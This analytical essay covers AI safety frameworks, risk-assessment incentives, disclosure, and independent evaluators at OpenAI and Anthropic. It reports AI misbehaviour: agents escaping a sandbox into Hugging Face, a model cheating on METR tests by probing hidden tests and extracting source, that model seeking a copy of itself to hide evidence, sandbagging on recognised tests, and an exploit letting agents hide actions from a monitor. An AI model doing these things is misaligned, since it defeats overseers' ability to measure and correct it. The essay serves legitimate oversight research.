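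A safety case written without a proper process can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers already believe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that writing the case had become a paperwork exercise. He found that the deaths were avoidable and that a careful case would have identified the fire hazard.

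An AI developer can make the same mistake after releasing several models without a disaster. The staff who write the next safety case have seen the earlier ones turn out well, and the launch date may already be set. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Robinson thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted AI laboratories to have overlapping protections, like those at nuclear plants and busy airports, so that no single human error could cause a catastrophe.

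OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible defence against paper safety, because it gives someone the job of proving the case wrong. It resembles a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous, which some AI researchers want reviewers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Their historical point is fair, but it doesn't show that a prepared opponent would be useless in AI. A bigger worry is that the dissenter works for the same company as the people who want to start the training run.

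Some critics go further and doubt that safety cases are worth having. Greenblatt thinks they harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer can stop testing once it has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections apply more to poor safety cases than to good ones. In established practice, engineers use the safety case to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and they keep evaluating military equipment until it is retired.

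The newer AI work already addresses part of the engineers' criticism. In the misuse example, testing continues for as long as the model is in use, and Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". But their case starts with a finished model, so it can't influence how the developer builds that model. OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier and require developers to examine training tasks and scoring before a run continues. They still start at reinforcement learning, after pretraining has given the model much of its knowledge, and they leave deployment to other reviews. Feakins and colleagues criticise this kind of division. But the safeguards at each stage are different, and a single case for everything could be too long for anyone to check. Separate cases seem workable if each one lists the premises it takes from the others and somebody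 reopens it when one of those premises changes.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) offers a more basic reply. Long is a doctoral student among the safety engineers at the University of York, where Feakins and colleagues also work. He doubts that safety engineers' methods can be applied to highly capable AI until some hard scientific problems are solved. He connects these problems with agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. Safety engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then specify the conditions in which it will operate. They generally focus on harm from its intended use, not deliberate attacks.

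The July incident shows why each of these steps is hard when the system is an AI agent. An engineer might have drawn the boundary around the sandbox, with Hugging Face outside it, but the agents crossed that boundary by themselves. This immediately changed their operating conditions, and the attack came from the system under test. Established methods could have led OpenAI to ask earlier what would happen if the sandbox failed, and to have a second safeguard ready. But they don't yet give developers a reliable way to list what a more capable model might try.

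## How costly safeguards distort the risk assessment

Thresholds and safety cases both depend on an estimate of the danger, usually made by someone who works for the developer. If a high estimate obliges the developer to pay for expensive safeguards or delay a release, the developer has an incentive to keep the estimate low. That incentive is stronger the more the rule requires at a given level of assessed risk.

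In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes this pressure at Anthropic, where he began working full-time in January 2025 and then helped rewrite the policy. People generally understood the old policy's next thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research, to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in that time without something close to a pause, possibly for years. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Because he was defending a decision to relax the policy,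 he had a reason to dwell on its faults, but he had no reason to invite doubt about Anthropic's past assessments, as his account also does.

The same policy had worked better one level down. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to jailbreak without it, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Making the models that hard to jailbreak was difficult but achievable. A company that faces a threshold can either meet the requirement or conclude that it doesn't apply, and the harder the requirement is to meet, the more tempting it is to conclude that it doesn't apply.

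### How an assessment can come out low without a lie

A danger that an assessor leaves out adds nothing to *r*, however large it is. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of twelve companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, and that most don't explain their choice. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research on them immature. Meta, which measures marginal risk, leaves out anything that attackers could already do another way. Each of these choices is defensible, but they all lower the assessed risk.

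Testers can also try less hard than an attacker would. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A tester who gives it one attempt will usually record a failure, while an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Five of the twelve frameworks gave no indication that testing should match what real attackers could do.

The timing of changes to thresholds also matters. A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities, and that the final version, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove a motive, but xAI gave outsiders no explanation that would rule one out. Anthropic did explain itself when it removed a threshold in 2026. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old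 policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Finally, a company can interpret its own framework in the way that requires the fewest safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protection against misalignment that a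 High cyber rating triggers. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the protection was necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed.

OpenAI also said that it had no definitive way to measure a model's ability to work autonomously. It left out safeguards for autonomy despite that uncertainty, though in the same release it treated uncertainty about cyber skills as a reason to add safeguards. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI denies that it broke the law, and its reading of the framework may be what the framework's writers intended. But it published the clarification in the safety report for the same model, when it already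 knew which reading would let the release go ahead.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company knows that its model is above a threshold. An honest assessment delays the release, at a cost *C*. A low assessment avoids the delay, but with probability *p* someone detects it and the company pays a penalty *F*. If the company cares only about money, honesty pays when

*pF ≥ C*.

Assume that the delay would cost USD 100 million. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to USD 1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Even if detection were certain, the company would save USD 99 million by under-assessing the risk, and the fine could match the cost of the delay only if a court counted the same conduct as at least 100 violations. If the penalty is instead 3% of turnover, a company with an annual turnover of USD 20 billion would face a fine (*F*) of USD 600 million.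 An honest assessment would then cost no more than under-assessing if the probability of detection (*p*) were at least 100/600, or about 17%.

The cost of a delay grows with its length, but the penalty stays the same. If a delay costs USD 100 million a month, a three-month delay raises the necessary *p* to 50%. Beyond six months, even the larger fine can't deter a company that is certain to be caught. A fixed penalty is therefore least effective when the required safeguard is very expensive, such as a long pause.

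In the calculation, *p* is the chance that the company pays a penalty, which may be much lower than the chance that someone becomes suspicious. An authority has to show that the company broke its rule, which is very hard to show when the rule tells the company to act "as appropriate".

Reputation and liability add to the cost of dishonesty. Let *R* be the business and trust that the company loses if someone exposes it, *a* the added chance of an accident for which it must pay, and *L* the payment. The condition becomes

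*p(F + R) + aL ≥ C*.

With a fine of USD 1 million, *p* = 10%, *R* = USD 500 million, *a* = 1% and *L* = USD 5 billion, the left side is USD 100.1 million, just enough to make honesty the more profitable choice. The fine contributes only USD 100,000 of that. But neither of the larger terms is dependable, because customers may not care about a broken safety promise, victims may be unable to trace the harm to the model, and a company can't pay out more than it owns.

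When safeguards increase in steps, the temptation to lower an estimate is concentrated near the threshold. Suppose stronger safeguards apply from *U* = 100. An assessor who lowers the estimate for a model at 105 by 5% saves the company all of *C*, while the same adjustment to a model at 150 saves nothing. A 5% adjustment is well within the range of honest disagreement, so *p* is very small. Many employees would refuse to sign a false report, but the inequality describes a subtler problem, in which people make a series of defensible choices that all lower the estimate.

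### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

A precise rule raises *p* because outsiders can tell when a company departs from it. Stelling and colleagues tested how precise the rules are by scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. One researcher scored each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

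| Company | Overall score | Score on internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so the demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. In other industries, internal auditors check the work of departments they don't answer to. Without such staff, those who made a series of convenient choices are often the ones best placed to notice it.

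Stelling and colleagues gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". They found that most companies use words like "may" or "as appropriate" for their most important actions, including pausing development. Some revisions added more of this language. Google DeepMind first wrote that new test results and threat models "will" lead it to update a safety case, but later wrote that it "may" update one if it thinks this necessary. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

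Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording is useful when nobody yet knows which practices work, and that a company can learn from a framework even if the framework doesn't make it accountable. They scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. Their employer, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, which came third. They also scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite. None of this affects the finding that matters most for *p*, since anyone can check whether a published rule uses "will" or "may".

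### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an assessor with nothing to gain must make choices that affect the result. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's "50% time horizon", the length of tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

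Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in a draft submission to find out what the secret tests were, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
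| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. Counting it as success makes sense to someone worried about hacking, who might care more that the model found a way to steal the answer. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids this choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The amount of cheating may also depend on how testers word their instructions.

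If a framework required stronger safeguards from 40 hours, a company could stay below the threshold just by using METR's usual method. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That evidence included benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so OpenAI also influenced the judgement that replaced the measurement.

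### When a model recognises a test

Sol cheated to raise its scores. A model that recognises a test could also lower its scores by hiding what it can do, or behave well only while it believes someone is watching. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment and described it as having substantial situational awareness. That makes a low score from a similar model harder to trust, though it doesn't mean Sol hid any abilities.

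The effect can be large. In the earlier example, an assessor who thought a model 20% likely to be dangerous lowered that to 1.8% after the model failed a test that misses 5% of dangerous models. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then fails on purpose. The test misses 52.5% of dangerous models, and after a failure the probability is

*0.2 × 0.525 / (0.2 × 0.525 + 0.8 × 0.7)* ≈ 16%.

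The assessor learns very little from the failed test. A high score is still informative if the model didn't cheat, because a model can't deliberately show an ability it lacks. A company that wants its risk to be rated low can truthfully report the failure and leave out how little it proves.

Measurements of behaviour have the same weakness. METR found Sol's visible misconduct reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents, and so would probably also notice something worse. The incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If a developer keeps changing its training until the monitors report fewer problems, the model may be safer or may just be hiding its misconduct better, and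 the developer can't tell which from the number of reports. METR says that tests before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's systems.

### When a weak rule lowers investment in safety

A rule can reduce safety even if everyone measures correctly and obeys. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer brings the product to safety level *β₀*, and the specialist then raises it to *β₁*. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. With a share *δ* for the developer, their profits are

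*developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²*

*specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²*.

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, not assessed risk, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the costs. Suppose the two companies split the revenue evenly, and *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* are all 1. Without regulation, the developer invests 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and the product's safety level reaches 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

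Now a regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer then invests nothing, because the specialist must still reach 0.4 to sell anything. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer's profit rises to 0.2 and the specialist's drops to 0.04, which is still more than it would earn by leaving the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of the revenue in which both companies get something, some requirement below the unregulated level has this effect, but no requirement at or above that level does.

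They also find that regulating both companies can help everyone. If the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both companies would have liked that outcome, but without a rule neither could trust the other to invest enough.

The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment, that revenue rises linearly with safety, and that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance. It also assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is and will pay more for a safer one, which seems doubtful for rare catastrophes. The theorem doesn't cover rules that apply only to frontier developers, as most safety frameworks do. It is more relevant to laws that regulate particular uses of AI but not the underlying model. The economic model also omits the incentive to under-assess risk. If the specialist could exaggerate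 its product's safety, actual safety might fall further.

### The charge that companies exaggerate

Some critics accuse AI companies of the opposite, overstating the danger of their models to make them seem impressive or to bring about strict rules that would burden smaller rivals. The calculation by Laufer and colleagues gives the second motive some support, because the developer gains from a rule that applies only to the specialist. They also offer a kinder explanation, that a company may call for regulation because it would willingly invest more in safety if others had to do the same.

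Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 offers some evidence for the charge. More than nine months after Anthropic applied ASL-3, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't rule the danger out, and in Karnofsky's view it still couldn't make a good enough case that the risk was low. The precaution may have been unnecessary, but this doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the risk.

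The burdens that companies accept are evidence against the charge that they exaggerate danger for publicity. Filters sometimes block harmless requests, and Anthropic had to deal with the complaints and with customers who wanted exemptions. A company seeking publicity could talk about danger without taking on that work. The pressure Karnofsky describes was also to assess the risk as lower. And OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is difficult to explain as marketing.

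Both accusations can be true of one company, because public warnings cost it little, while formal findings can commit it to expensive safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity, but the company interpreted its framework as not requiring protection against misalignment at that rating. This is consistent with overstating danger to attract attention and understating it to save money, but also with an honest rating and an honest dispute about wording. A company's finding deserves more trust when the company itself bears a burden as a result, and its warning deserves less when the burden falls mainly on competitors.

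### Remedies

Anthropic's remedy in 2026 was to make honesty easier. Karnofsky argues that a Risk Report is easier to write honestly when a bad conclusion doesn't automatically force the company to stop. In the inequality, this lowers *C*, so even a small penalty is sufficient. The drawback is that a high assessment then requires less of the company. Williams and Freund think this is better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have honoured. They say that if Anthropic had retained the pause commitment and relied on an exception for competitors' behaviour, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own model added little risk. But they warn that Anthropic still writes most of the reports without independent review and is in effect "grading its own homework".

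Precautionary triggers, which require safeguards until someone has ruled the danger out, prevent a company from benefiting from an inconclusive result. They work well for safeguards that are cheap or already in place. When safeguards are expensive, the company is instead under pressure to loosen its standard for ruling the danger out. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how this can happen, since the company took a precautionary view of the model's cyber skills but not of its autonomy. A framework should therefore state the burden of proof for every condition that triggers a safeguard, including those in its definitions.

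A company can also fix its tests in advance by publishing the tasks, the number of attempts, the instructions and the scoring before it sees any results. Anterola and colleagues similarly propose that the whole industry share a measurement procedure as well as minimum thresholds. They observe that companies often rely on private tests, so nobody else can verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A scoring rule fixed in advance would have prevented a company from choosing among the three readings of Sol after seeing them. But it would not have established which reading was right, and a rule written before models cheated this much might have handled cheating badly.

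One way to guard against a bad rule is to publish every defensible reading of a test result, as METR did, and to treat the danger as not ruled out if the readings fall on different sides of a threshold. This would sometimes impose precautions on a harmless model, but it would also give developers a reason to build tests that are harder to cheat on, because a clearer result could spare them the safeguards.

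Separate assessors don't bear the losses from the delay, so *C* doesn't affect them directly, but they may still depend on the developer for access. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. In the study of twelve frameworks, no company promised not to interfere with outside findings. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company can meet a commitment to outside audits by choosing auditors who lack expertise or independence.

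If independent assessors re-examined one model in five and caught every under-assessment, *p* would be 20%. That would deter a company facing a delay costing USD 100 million if the fine were USD 600 million, but would have almost no effect if the fine were USD 1 million. A rule could instead keep the stronger safeguards in place until an assessor the company did not choose confirmed the low rating. The company would gain nothing by under-assessing unless it could also mislead the assessor.

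## What outsiders can see of the rule and its results

Outsiders can check a company's decision only if they can see enough of the rule *f*, the assessed risk *r*, the safeguards *S* and the evidence. Companies publish some of this, show more to evaluators they choose, and keep the rest private.

### What each part reveals by itself

A published rule shows what a company has promised. Outsiders can compare it with rivals' rules and notice when a new version replaces "will" with "may", as Stelling and colleagues did. But they can't learn anything about a particular model from the rule alone.

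An assessed risk, such as "High in cybersecurity", is a useful warning, but without the rule a reader can't tell what the company has to do about it.

People who use a product can see some of its safeguards, such as refusals, identity checks and suspended accounts. They can't see how well the company protects its model weights or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitors. What they see can also mislead them. With every filter on, a customer using the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested could not have known that the model itself refused almost nothing.

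Evidence is the most useful of the four because experts can use it to make their own estimates of *r*. They may still disagree, as the three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's test results showed, and they need the rule to know whether their disagreement changes which safeguards are required.

A company complies with its rule if its safeguards are at least as strong as *f(r)*. Suppose the company uses the ceiling rule from earlier, *s ≥ 1 − T/U*, with *T* = 1, and outsiders know that a model's safeguards remove 95% of the harm. Those safeguards comply if *U* is 20 or less. If the company's own staff put *U* at 100, the rule requires 99%, and the residual risk of 5 is five times the ceiling. Outsiders who can't see *r* can't tell these cases apart. Since some value of *r* will justify almost any set of safeguards, they can hardly ever show that a company broke its rule.

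Publishing *r* makes that check possible. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the framework, the model's High rating and an account of the protections were public. But outsiders couldn't examine the views of the internal experts OpenAI cited in reply.

Even when a company has plainly acted on its assessment, the assessment may be wrong. Suppose 20% of the models near a threshold have really crossed it, and their developers admit this half the time. When a developer says its model is below the threshold, the chance that it has crossed is still

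*0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8)* ≈ 11%.

If an evaluator with access to the evidence would expose four-fifths of the false statements, the chance falls to about 2.4%.

### Who sees what

The table shows what each group could typically see in late 2026. The last column depends on which country's law applies.

| | The public | METR's team at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Government testing institutes | Regulators |
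|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Published framework | Framework and internal practice | Framework; some also see safety-case documents | Published framework | Published framework |
| Assessed risk | A rating or summary | The company's internal reasoning | Material on agreed questions | The institute's own findings | What the law makes companies report |
| Safeguards | What the product reveals and the company describes | Internal tools and practices | Monitoring and tests within an agreed scope | Whatever versions the company supplies | What the law makes companies report |
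| Evidence | Selected scores and summaries | Most internal evidence, with named exceptions | Selected models, data and records | Results of the institute's own tests | Mainly reportable incidents |

### What frameworks and system cards leave out

OpenAI publishes two overlapping rules, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The governance framework explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or USD 1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. Anyone checking a decision has to know which document OpenAI was applying.

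The governance framework describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control. OpenAI writes that it decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but the tier descriptions contain no scores. The final decision also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Using judgment is sensible because a single test can mislead, but it means that even a reader with every score couldn't work out the model's tier.

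OpenAI has committed to documenting its reasons whenever it accepts a model's residual risk, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The commitment contains no mention of publication. A public list of the conditions would be very useful to outsiders, who could then watch for them.

System cards give outsiders some of the results for each model. The card for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 78.05% on OpenAI's research bugs, which means the model fixed 32 of 41. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so a careful reader can see that the measurement is rough. But unless OpenAI shares the bugs, nobody else can check the scoring or give the same test to a rival's model.

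OpenAI was fairly open about Astra's cyber abilities, and even reported Irregular's results, which didn't obviously support the Critical rating. Readers knew the rating and much of the protection, but OpenAI had not published a list of Critical safeguards, so they couldn't compare the protection with a standard set in advance.

The company also decides how much of an outside tester's work goes into the system card. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Those findings may only compare a model with earlier ones. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims,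 than the earlier models it used as baselines. This finding is reassuring only to readers who already thought those models were safe enough.

Common disclosure standards would help. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two that its staff worked on. STREAM covers what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

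### Numbers that nobody outside can check

The Greek site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI published its perplexity figures to help establish a common measure of progress. But outsiders can't verify the figures without the private code behind them.

Verification matters because log-perplexity is an average over a body of text, and the choice of text can shift it. Take a model that scores 0.76. If its developer replaced a tenth of the test with very repetitive code on which the model scores 0.10, the average would become

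*0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.10* = 0.694.

The model would appear to have reached the range where OpenAI expects new abilities, even though it hadn't improved. Once an agreed limit was in force, a developer would be tempted to make its model look less capable instead. Replacing a tenth of the test with text on which the model scores 1.30 would raise a true score of 0.70 to 0.76. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done either, but readers couldn't tell from the published figures.

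An evaluator could fix this without seeing OpenAI's code by running every company's model on the same private text. Methods for such tests already exist. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evaluator would need to score the models per character instead of per token, because companies split text into tokens differently.

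### The case for secrecy

Anthropic withheld the weapons scenarios it had prioritised for Opus 4 because some details of a threat are useful mainly to attackers. For nuclear weapons, the state also keeps information from developers. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that much of the information needed to study the risk is classified, so nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting.

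Details of safeguards can help people get around them. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the system. Publishing the exploit before OpenAI had repaired the system would have been reckless.

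Third, companies fear that evaluators who work inside several laboratories could carry trade secrets from one to another or have them stolen. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

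These reasons justify withholding particular details from particular people, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding whole assessments. To check whether a company followed its rule, the public needs the rating, the safeguards the rating required, and confirmation from someone who has seen the weapons scenarios, but not the scenarios themselves. This approach, called graded disclosure, gives readers the information their task requires and gives the rest to a smaller group.

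Secrecy about safeguards can often be temporary. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI has since told the evaluators that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. If the patches work, there is little reason left to keep those flaws secret, and if they don't, the public has an even stronger interest in knowing that someone should check them.

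Trade secrets are harder to deal with because information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, as a person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters. For example, the growth in computing power from one model to the next is commercially sensitive, but it helps an assessor judge how large a jump in ability to expect. An attested summary is a reasonable compromise, since the evaluator could see the exact figure and tell the public that the increase was less than threefold.

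Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. In the summer exercise, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, however, it told readers that it had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone, among other things, after feedback from OpenAI, and that the two had failed to agree on how to describe some matters.

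A report can also have no redactions and still rest on hidden evidence, as Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 does. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any redactions, but that the section relied substantially on private tests, private monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have kept these private, but it does try to mark the conclusions that depend on private evidence, which helps readers decide which ones to take on trust. METR had done the same when it used internal documents, written answers and interviews to review an earlier Anthropic report (METR, 2025).

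### What Anthropic allows its evaluators

Formal arrangements of this kind are recent. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments yet. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them continuing access.

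Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter, after an internal review.

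METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.

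Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and it could presumably decline to renew an agreement with one that embarrassed it. It says evaluators must be financially and operationally independent. Its agreement with the consultancy Accenture will test that standard, since Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least USD 1 billion in this area over five years.

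METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, so readers had to wait about two months or more for an outside opinion on it. The reviews can still improve the next report.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length.

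| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about internal-only models |
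| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, of how test results affect decisions to release models.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, records of training runs that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question partly trained versions. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and the detection of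 misbehaviour. OpenAI may redact confidential information, so Apollo can't always show its evidence, but it can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A tighter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

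There is a fair argument for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But a company's attestation is very different from that of an outsider who has checked the evidence, because the company is confirming facts about itself. The alternative is independent proof, which may depend on documents that OpenAI is entitled to withhold.

A refusal can still tell readers something. Suppose one in five staff disclosures is damaging, and OpenAI declines to attest to half of the damaging ones and a tenth of the rest. The chance that a refused disclosure is damaging is then

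*0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1)* ≈ 56%.

That is a strong warning, although readers might learn little about what the problem was. If OpenAI refused harmless requests just as often, for example because its lawyers were cautious, readers would learn nothing from a refusal.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would be unlikely to approach them. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

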